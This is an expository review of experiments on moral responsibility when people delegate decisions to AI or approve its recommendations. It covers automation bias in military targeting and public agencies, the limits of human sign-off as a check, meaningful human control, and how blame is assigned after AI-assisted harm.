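Two economic experiments connect delegation to responsibility. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave more than 5,600 people in Germany and the United States a real moral choice. Participants could donate $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would give vitamin A to seven children. Both protect young children from life-threatening conditions. Some participants could also hand the choice to another participant, and others could hand it to an AI. Those who delegated would never learn the result.

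In the first study of 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI, and about 7% when they could give it to another person. In the larger second study, the figures were 28% and 18%. This is surprising because people usually say in surveys that they don't want machines to make moral decisions, though they seem to mind less when they would otherwise have to decide themselves.

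People who delegated a decision rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who decided for themselves, and about another quarter of a point lower if they had delegated to an AI. These figures can't show that delegating caused the difference, because people chose whether to delegate, and those who dislike responsibility may be more likely both to delegate and to give low ratings.

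The stronger evidence comes from a comparison in which the researchers randomly varied whether the donation was real. Delegation to AI rose from 26% when the choice was hypothetical to 30% when one in ten donations would be paid, while delegation to humans fell from 21% to 16%. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people turn to AI to escape the burden of a real decision. They had not expected the drop in delegation to humans, and it is not obvious why the same burden would cause it.

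In the first study, the researchers asked participants why they had delegated. Of those who chose an AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision and 19% mentioned responsibility. Of those who chose a human, 4% expected a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people delegate to a human to avoid responsibility and to an AI because they think it is good at the task.

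Hüholt and Szech suspect that people hold this belief because it is convenient. In the second study, people who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make moral decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63), perhaps because they wanted to use the AI and talked themselves into trusting it. People who could delegate only to a human showed no such difference. The effect is small, but it suggests that asking officials why they trust a system may not reveal their motives. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so people who expected better judgement from it got an imitation of other participants' judgement.

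Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied selfishness. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, but it only carried out the transfer, by giving the stranger a payment code, and using it made the experiment take much longer. About 35% used it anyway, and they gave away significantly less money.

Participants who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This is hard to explain unless involving it eased their conscience, and it counts against the explanation that selfish people were simply more likely to use it. People who held the AI more responsible also used it more. An AI that makes no choices may therefore still help people who want to feel less responsible for short-changing someone, as long as it acts as an intermediary.

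### A bank clerk and her AI colleague

Other experiments suggest that an AI can make people take *more* responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. They were not told which member was at fault. Half the cases involved two humans, and the other half a human and an AI. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible one human member was, who was either themselves or an employee.

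| Mistake | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | The participant's | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial information (study 2) | An employee's | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | An employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | The participant's | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | The participant's | 45.3 | 55.6 |
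| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | An employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Participants always assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 13 points. (A summary table in the paper puts the largest difference at 14, but only 13 fits the paper's analysis.) It made no significant difference whether the mistake was serious or only caused another team some overtime. Participants also took more responsibility themselves when their teammate was an AI, just as they assigned more to others.

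Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. People assume the AI does what its makers and its employer set it up to do, so the person working with it has the real discretion. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. This suggests they may be right, but participants rated autonomy straight after assigning responsibility, on almost the same kind of slider. Someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee might have rated her as more autonomous to be consistent.

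The researchers also tested whether people took responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth, or because they thought it had less of a mind than a human. Neither explained the results. The researchers did not preregister any of the four studies, meaning they did not commit in advance to a plan for analysing the data. Still, the same pattern appeared in all four, and in three it was far stronger than chance would be likely to produce.

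### Can both be right?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. The cadets rated their responsibility with an AI and without one. The bank studies compared an AI teammate with a human teammate, and nobody worked alone. People may well feel most responsible when they decide alone, less with an AI, and least with a human partner. If so, giving an analyst an AI might increase their sense of responsibility if it replaces a human colleague and reduce it if they used to work alone.

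The bank slider adds to the difference because it makes people divide responsibility between two teammates, so assigning more to the human means assigning less to the AI. The cadets could have given themselves 100 with or without an AI. Their scale measured how responsible they felt, whereas the slider mostly measured how participants thought responsibility should be divided.

But the comparison group can't explain everything, because Hüholt and Szech also compared AI with humans and found the opposite. People felt less responsible after delegating to an AI than after delegating to a person. One possible reason is that their participants gave the donation decision away completely, so they had nothing left to check. A bank clerk who works with an AI can still check what it does, so it makes sense to hold her responsible if she doesn't.

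It may also matter that the bank clerks had to explain a scandal, while the donors had done no harm and never learned what the AI chose. People looking for someone to blame may find it unsatisfying to blame a machine. This fits with *Split-Second Decisions*, in which participants readjusted their sense of responsibility when the AI made an obvious error. People may feel less responsible before a decision and more responsible after it has gone wrong, but no experiment has yet followed the same people through both stages with real consequences.

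Self-interest is another possible explanation. Hüholt and Szech report that Dong and Bocian (2024) found people put more responsibility on an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. Similarly, participants in the fourth bank study who had an AI teammate rated their own responsibility 8.5 points lower than that of an employee in the same situation. But the difference was 9.8 points with a human teammate, so participants did not excuse themselves more when the teammate was an AI.

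Hüholt and Szech also cite an experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) that found no significant difference in how responsible people felt when they shared a decision with a human and when they shared it with a machine. Sharing with either made them more selfish. On this evidence, sharing a decision matters more than whether it is shared with a human or a machine.

If perceived autonomy does drive the results at the bank, they may not last. People hold the human responsible because they see the AI as a tool with narrow instructions. AI agents now browse, buy things and send messages on their own initiative, so people may come to see them as having real discretion. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI has broad authority to act.

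### Cents, donations and grey cells

None of these participants had much at stake. A dishonest person could gain at most about 25 cents more than average from ten dice rolls, and the "allies" whom the cadets killed were grey cells on a grid. Hüholt and Szech's donations were real and could affect whether a child lived, but only one in ten was paid. Making that choice real increased delegation to AI by four percentage points, which doesn't show that delegation would keep increasing if the decision were whether to kill someone. An officer who knows he is about to kill may want to hand over the decision more than a donor does, or may insist on making it himself.

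The people in the studies also differ from those who make lethal and coercive decisions at work. The cadets all came from one academy in Belgium. They had military training and some knowledge of the law of war, but presumably few had ever ordered a strike. The bank studies recruited online volunteers, who weren't required to work in a bank and had no job at risk. No one in the studies used the same system for months, and a caseworker who has approved 10,000 of an algorithm's recommendations may feel very differently about their responsibility from a volunteer who has seen 45.

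All the ratings are self-reported, which is a problem especially in the bank studies, where participants only read about the mistake and accepting responsibility had no consequences. The same clerk might give a very different rating if the bank intended to fire whoever was at fault.

It is also unclear whether feeling less responsible makes people act worse. In the drone pilot study, cadets felt less responsible but did not attack significantly more often. In the dice experiments, people cheated much more but reported no clear change in their moral emotions. Tontrup and Sprigman come closest to linking the two, since their participants gave away less money and held the AI more responsible. But the task was dividing ten dollars, with no target's file to review and nobody to protect.

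## Does human approval of an AI's output work as a real check?

Armies and agencies that use decision-support systems usually have a person approve each output, and they describe that person as a safeguard. This works only if the person can tell bad recommendations from good ones and will reject the bad ones. However responsible the approving officer feels, he protects the baker only if he rejects the recommendation to kill him.

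### Automation bias

People who trust a machine's output too readily may act wrongly or fail to act when they should. An officer makes an error of commission if he strikes the baker's house because the system gave the baker a score of 84. He makes an error of omission if he overlooks a van full of explosives because the system did not flag its driver.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give two reasons why people over-rely on machines. People tend to avoid the mental effort of checking when they already have an answer. They may also use the machine as a "moral buffer" against guilt in case the decision turns out badly.

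Deferring to an automated system can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated tracking system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

Better software can make people worse at checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made more errors in checking automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who handles 100 files a day has about five errors to find each day if one recommendation in 20 is wrong, but only about one every two working weeks if one in 1,000 is wrong, which gives him little reason to keep looking.

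This affects how far anyone can fairly blame the officer. The control principle requires some foresight, and an officer who can't detect errors doesn't know which files to reject. If an inquiry asks why he approved the strike on the baker, he can only reply that the system recommended it. His signature makes him formally answerable, but he has no judgement of his own to explain. He may still deserve blame for signing files he knew he couldn't check, but that is a different fault from misjudging the baker, and he shares it with whoever designed the procedure.

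An agency can't prove that its officers are a real check on the system by counting how many recommendations they reject. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and the officers reject 100 of its recommendations, or 10%. If they choose at random, they will reject about 5 of the wrong recommendations, leaving about 45 errors among the remaining 900, the same 5% error rate as before. If they can recognise errors, they might reject 40 of the wrong recommendations and 60 of the right ones, leaving 10 errors among the remaining 900, or about 1%.

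### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. Participants played drone operators on 12 missions. On each mission they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

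After participants answered, a robot gave its own opinion. It disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

| | Students in a laboratory | US adults online |
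|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's disagreement reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. Most first answers were right, so the robot's random objections led people to abandon more right answers than wrong ones. The online participants did worse than chance. People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so the loss across all 12 missions was about half as large.

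The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a humanlike robot 68% of the time and to a machine that only displayed text 65% of the time. Those who thought the robot was intelligent deferred more often, which suggests that they trusted its ability and were not just being polite. Participants were also somewhat harder to persuade to strike than to hold fire.

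Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers and could not look at the symbol again, so it was reasonable to defer to a robot they believed was good at the task. The participants' mistake was to believe this without evidence, since nobody told them how well the robot was doing. The researchers stress that the task does not resemble real targeting and that they tested no military or police experts. Their result is therefore most relevant to approvers who can't go back to the evidence, such as the analyst who has only a one-page summary of the baker's file.

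### Who resists bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested a task in which people could check the advice. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked them to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then received right or wrong advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

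People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most. They changed their answer after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, giving military analysts a brief introduction to AI might make them trust it more than they should. This is speculative, because the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

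Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, since the AI was often correct. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the researchers estimated that when the AI gave wrong advice, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%.

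The researchers suggest that military training may have helped, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and people had become more familiar with AI in the meantime.

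Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% of the time when told testing was still under way. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were taking the researchers' word for it, as the approving officer does when he relies on the supplier's tests. Kahn and colleagues count the result in the cadets' favour, and it is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but this reliance makes the result less reassuring.

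People can also reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress. The researchers' experiment is weaker evidence of this kind of error. They report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but they counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. The totals suggest that many of these people's first answers already matched the AI's advice.

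### Labels on a video feed

Some people seem to ignore AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others had 81 trainee officers in Australia play a gunner who protects colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition AI, and the labels could be wrong.

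The labels had no significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred it for 27 of the trainees. The labels still made no significant difference.

Ignoring the labels led to mistakes. One of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera. For clear footage of a person in military clothing, the researchers' statistical model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person had a rifle, but only 32% if the person had the camera. This means most trainees would have shot someone for holding a camera. A correct label did not measurably reduce that risk.

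The trainees had good reasons to disregard the software. The researchers had warned them that it made mistakes, and half of its labels were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting it after the first error they noticed. They also felt little urgency. An army would not field a system this bad, and the researchers recommend that future experiments use one that is right about 80% of the time. With only 27 people watching blurred footage, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The trainees didn't ignore the labels entirely, since they said wrong ones had hurt their decisions in 45% of cases.

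Dobos and colleagues, writing about the same experiments, argue that too little reliance on AI may be as real a problem as too much. Their results and Holbrook's seem to conflict, since the advice in both was about as useful as a coin toss. But the trainees could watch the person on the screen while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second. People may rely on the machine only when they can't see for themselves. No experiment has tested this directly by giving the same people both tasks.

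### Three months with a robot adviser

These experiments were short, and officers may trust an adviser more after working with it for a long time. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

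Each cadet then answered a written dilemma about a war. One option saved all the civilians and sacrificed all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths. The opposite option sacrificed all the civilians, with about 4 million deaths. The other three options were compromises. The assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot persuaded 49% of its cadets and the human persuaded 48%. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again.

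At most 8% of the cadets' explanations resembled "just following orders". Most gave a moral reason, such as that fewer people would die or that soldiers had accepted the risks of war. One cadet in the robot group wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations on each side and did not make them defer blindly.

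That is plausible, but people often don't know what has influenced them, and the assistant had just supplied one of the reasons they gave. The study also had no group that answered the dilemma three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Since the dilemma had no correct answer, the results measure the assistant's influence and not the cadets' ability to catch its mistakes.

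An officer influenced by software may sincerely explain a decision to strike as his own judgement. His explanation would sound much the same whether or not he had checked the software's recommendation, so investigators could have difficulty telling whether he had.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Many laws allow public agencies to use algorithms as long as a person oversees the final decision. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that legislators have relied on this safeguard without properly examining whether it works. If people can't oversee algorithms as intended, requiring oversight reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its flaws.

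Suppose a city council asks whether its benefits software accuses innocent people of fraud. The agency replies that a caseworker approves every penalty, and the council asks nothing further. If the caseworker can't tell which accusations are false, this approval doesn't make claimants any safer. It may leave them worse off, because without it the council might have asked how often the software is wrong.

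Green's conclusion depends on how well people can oversee the system. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants watched the start of spaceship landings in a computer game and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right 68% of the time when a human expert was flying and 58% when an AI was, and they didn't realise that they were worse at predicting the AI. A supervisor needs to anticipate failures in order to step in, and experience with human subordinates may not help with a machine that makes different mistakes.

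Others think that better training, time and interfaces can make oversight work. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) accepts that AI can undermine human judgement in military decisions. He proposes mandatory override mechanisms, tools to help users match their trust to a system's reliability, and training for the specific setting.

The ability to override a system achieves little by itself, since Holbrook's participants could override the robot on every mission and usually didn't. The West Point results give some support for training, with the reservations above. For interfaces, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants gave an answer before the robot did, and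 most changed it when the robot gave a different one. Deciding first probably helps only when people have good evidence to decide on.

The case for giving people more time to review an AI's output is fairly strong. Salatino and colleagues, whose drone experiment gave Belgian cadets and officers 15 or 4 seconds to decide, cite two earlier studies of time pressure. In one, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage. They did worse with less time, with or without an automated aid, and they accepted many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In the other, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions, and they caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

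Salatino's team expected the same in their own experiment but report that neither the AI nor the deadline affected how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the dilemmas. These attack rates can't show whether hurried participants missed more of the AI's mistakes.

The reply to Green succeeds only where an agency provides the time and training and can show that they work. A law that merely requires a human to approve each decision guarantees neither the time nor the training. An agency could test whether they work by slipping files with known errors into an officer's queue and counting how many the officer catches.

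Christen and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that a person decides and the AI objects if it detects a mistake. In their example, defenders have to bring down a terrorist drone somewhere over a city as it heads for a stadium. An AI picks a park because few people are there, and a hurried supervisor approves without noticing that a kindergarten is holding its garden party there. Others then blame the supervisor for a choice he could hardly have second-guessed, making him what the researchers call a "moral scapegoat". If he had chosen the site himself, he might have looked at who was in the park, and the decision would have been more clearly his.

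This would give the person a judgement of his own to defend. But Holbrook's experiments used much the same sequence. People decided first, and when the machine objected, they abandoned their decision about 60% of the time. If the supervisor chose another site and the AI objected, he might well switch to the park.

### Tracking and tracing

If a signature is not enough to show real control, a test of control must include other conditions. Diplomats and campaigners who discuss autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", but critics complain that the term has no agreed meaning. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018.

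**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If its users want to spare civilians, its behaviour should change when a target turns out to be a civilian. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine as well as the software.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

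Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A missile defence system could satisfy both while firing by itself, if it reliably attacked only missiles and the officer who switched it on understood its limits. A person can also approve every action a system proposes without satisfying either condition.

An officer might have 20 seconds per target, roughly the time in disputed press reports about Israeli strikes in Gaza. He sees the baker's name, his score and a map, but not the crucial fact that the baker's phone number used to belong to the baker's cousin. The software missed this fact, and the officer cannot discover it in 20 seconds. The procedure would treat the baker the same way whether or not he was a fighter, so it fails the tracking condition in his case.

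The officer doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, because he doesn't know how the system weighs evidence or that relatives here pass their phones on to each other. But only one person needs to satisfy it, and a commander might if she has studied the system's errors and accepts that the families of its victims may rightly blame her. If the army removed the officer, the baker would still die and the commander would still be responsible, so the officer's approval adds no control.

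If the officer instead has 20 minutes, the phone records and training in how the system fails, he can see that the number changed hands last spring, ask the data engineer how often that happens and look for other evidence that the baker is a fighter. He can then reject the recommendation for a reason that the software missed, so the procedure is far better at tracking. He also satisfies the tracing condition himself, as long as he knows that others may fairly hold him responsible. If he approves the strike without opening the phone records, he deserves blame in a way that the officer with 20 seconds does not.

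This kind of checking takes a lot of staff time. One officer can get through 1,000 recommendations in less than six hours at 20 seconds each, but at 20 minutes each the same work takes 333 hours, or a full working week for more than eight officers. An army that bought the system to strike faster may not want to spend that much time on checking.

Twenty minutes is not always enough, either. The American crews in Kabul followed Zemari Ahmadi for eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber. If the phone records wrongly list the baker as the number's owner throughout, the officer could become more confident in the mistake by studying them carefully. He needs evidence from outside that database, such as a report from someone who knows the neighbourhood, and a superior who will accept "I'm not sure" as a reason not to strike.

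## Whom do other people blame when an AI-assisted decision does harm?

An officer who had 20 minutes and the phone records deserves more blame for the baker's death than one who had 20 seconds and a score. Journalists, voters and the baker's relatives may not make that distinction, because they seldom know who could have stopped the strike, and many will want to punish someone before they find out.

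### Wanting someone to punish

When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. Psychologists have found that people tend to punish for retribution even when they say they care only about deterrence. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher argues that robots will often frustrate this desire. As robots do more, they will cause more harm for which there may be no such culprit, as Matthias and Sparrow also argue. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

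It is much easier to make sure victims get compensation. A legislature can make manufacturers pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund.

Someone who believes in punishing people only because they deserve it could reply that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he thinks the frustrated wish to punish is still dangerous. People may lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves, or pick a scapegoat. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) gives a possible example from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Afterwards, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed the passengers, who had nothing to do with her death.

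Kneer and Christen point out that people can misplace blame in two ways. They may blame someone who lacked control, such as a programmer who took every precaution, or they may blame the machine and so excuse a person who did have control. Danaher worries that companies could exploit this tendency to excuse people. Some experiments suggest that people hold a robot more responsible when it looks human, so a manufacturer might avoid blame by designing its product that way.

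### A war crime in three countries

To test whom people blame, Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers into a short story, which 307 people read online. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

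In the table, the midpoint is 4, and the gaps are in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

| | US (103 people) | Japan (87) | Germany (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI pilot | Above the midpoint | Near the midpoint | Above the midpoint |
| How much more responsible the human pilot was | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Responsibility of the general who sent the human | Not clearly above the midpoint | Above the midpoint | Not clearly above the midpoint |
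| Responsibility of the general who sent the AI | Above the midpoint | Above the midpoint | Above the midpoint |
| How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or a machine did it. Many held the machine morally responsible, which Sparrow had assumed people would baulk at doing. They probably didn't just mean that the machine, EMEX2, dropped the bomb, because they had already answered a separate question about who caused the deaths. Germans distinguished most sharply between the human and the machine, although the differences between countries on this point were not quite statistically significant.

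People held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot, EMEX2, than for sending the human pilot, Woods, but still less responsible than Woods. Replacing Woods with an AI therefore shifted some responsibility to the general and left much of the rest with a machine that no one can punish. The average responsibility rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions.

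Whether participants treated the general unfairly depends on who is right in the philosophical dispute about responsibility gaps, and on what Smith knew about EMEX2 when he sent it. The experiment did not vary what Smith knew.

### Launching or cancelling a strike

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked about a strike that is harder to judge than bombing soldiers who have surrendered. In their scenario, based on the film *Eye in the Sky*, a missile would kill terrorists who are about to carry out a suicide bombing, but it might also kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

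In the first of three studies, 26% of participants thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was wrong. Ratings of blame showed a similar pattern, which appeared again in a second study of 549 people.

Participants seemed to hold humans and machines to the same standard. Whether they had read about the pilot, the drone or the AI, at least 80% said that it *should* launch the strike. Malle and colleagues suggest that people blame a pilot for cancelling because he defied his commanders, and excuse him for launching because they had approved it. To test this, they told some participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points out of 100 to 8.5, although this change was not quite statistically significant.

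By this account, an approving officer who blocks a strike that his superiors want may attract more blame than one who allows it. But most participants thought the strike was right, and his superiors' approval may protect the officer much less once the public knows that the man was a baker and that two children died with him.

The results also leave out many people who didn't think a machine could be a moral agent. In the first study, the researchers excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of the excluded people had given the machine little or no blame.

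### Punishing people who took advice

EMEX2 and the autonomous drone made the final decision, but most military and police AI only gives advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether people are punished less when they have received bad advice. The experiment used real money so that punishing someone had a cost.

Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, urging one choice or the other. Another 633 people then judged their choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

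Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.3 if the advice had encouraged selfishness and 6.1 if it had encouraged generosity. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, which was worth 13 pence to the decision-maker. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference.

Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. They assigned 64% of it to people who followed selfish advice from an AI and 62% to those who followed such advice from a human. The difference was statistically significant, but evaluators didn't punish people who followed the AI more. Leib and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been too small for evaluators to think extra punishment was worth paying for. Evaluators could punish only the decision-maker, so they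 may also have given less attention to who the adviser was.

The extra punishment for ignoring good advice could apply to an officer who is free to overrule his software. If he strikes someone against its advice, he may be treated more harshly than if he'd had no software. That gives him a reason to be careful, but it might also discourage him from using his own judgement.

### The moral crumple zone

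In these experiments, participants knew exactly who had done what. After a real accident the public often doesn't, and the most visible person can take most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person has little real control but takes the blame for a failure of the wider system, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a human being.

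One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the flight computers handed control to the pilots and stopped protecting the plane against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Another tried to correct this, but neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The plane was soon tilted so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

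French investigators blamed the equipment, the training and the crew's reactions, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish accepts that the pilots made serious mistakes. But Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and was replacing them, though it had not yet replaced this plane's. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and people lose skills they rarely use. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

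Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and by the time newspapers covered the story, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her comparison suggests that blame also depends on whether the operator seems to have had a chance to step in.

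Elaine Herzberg's death fits this description. Video showed the safety driver of the Uber car looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault but that the driver might be charged. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that a system that might have braked automatically was switched off. Prosecutors never charged Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but the people who designed the software and switched off the automatic braking had more control over how the car behaved.

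Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens. The bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues offer some independent support, since participants held an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when her teammate was an AI. The officer who approved the strike on the baker is an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone, because his name is on the file and he could formally have refused.

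### Can leaders use AI to avoid blame?

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One way to avoid blame is to pass an unpopular decision to somebody else. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked even when that person had no real power over the outcome.

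The paper's own experiment tested whether delegating to a machine shifts blame. Participants solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether to submit their own results or those of an agent, which was either another participant or an algorithm. The algorithm was exactly as accurate as the people in the room. The choice affected how much money a third person earned, and that person could then reward or punish whoever had made the choice.

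When things went badly, people who had delegated to the algorithm fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a human, but when things went well, the choice made no difference. Participants didn't seem to expect this, since they were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a human. A minister with professional advisers might recognize the advantage sooner.

Kneer and Christen cite this result as consistent with theirs, but the closest comparison shows the opposite, because their general was judged *more* responsible when he sent an AI. The difference may come from what the human subordinate did. Woods deliberately killed men who had surrendered, so he took most of the blame and the general took little. In the puzzle experiment, the human agent had only made mistakes, so the person who delegated could not shift the blame to a guilty subordinate. If this explanation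 is right, delegating to an AI instead of a human reduces a leader's blame when the human would have made an honest mistake and increases it when the human would have committed a crime.

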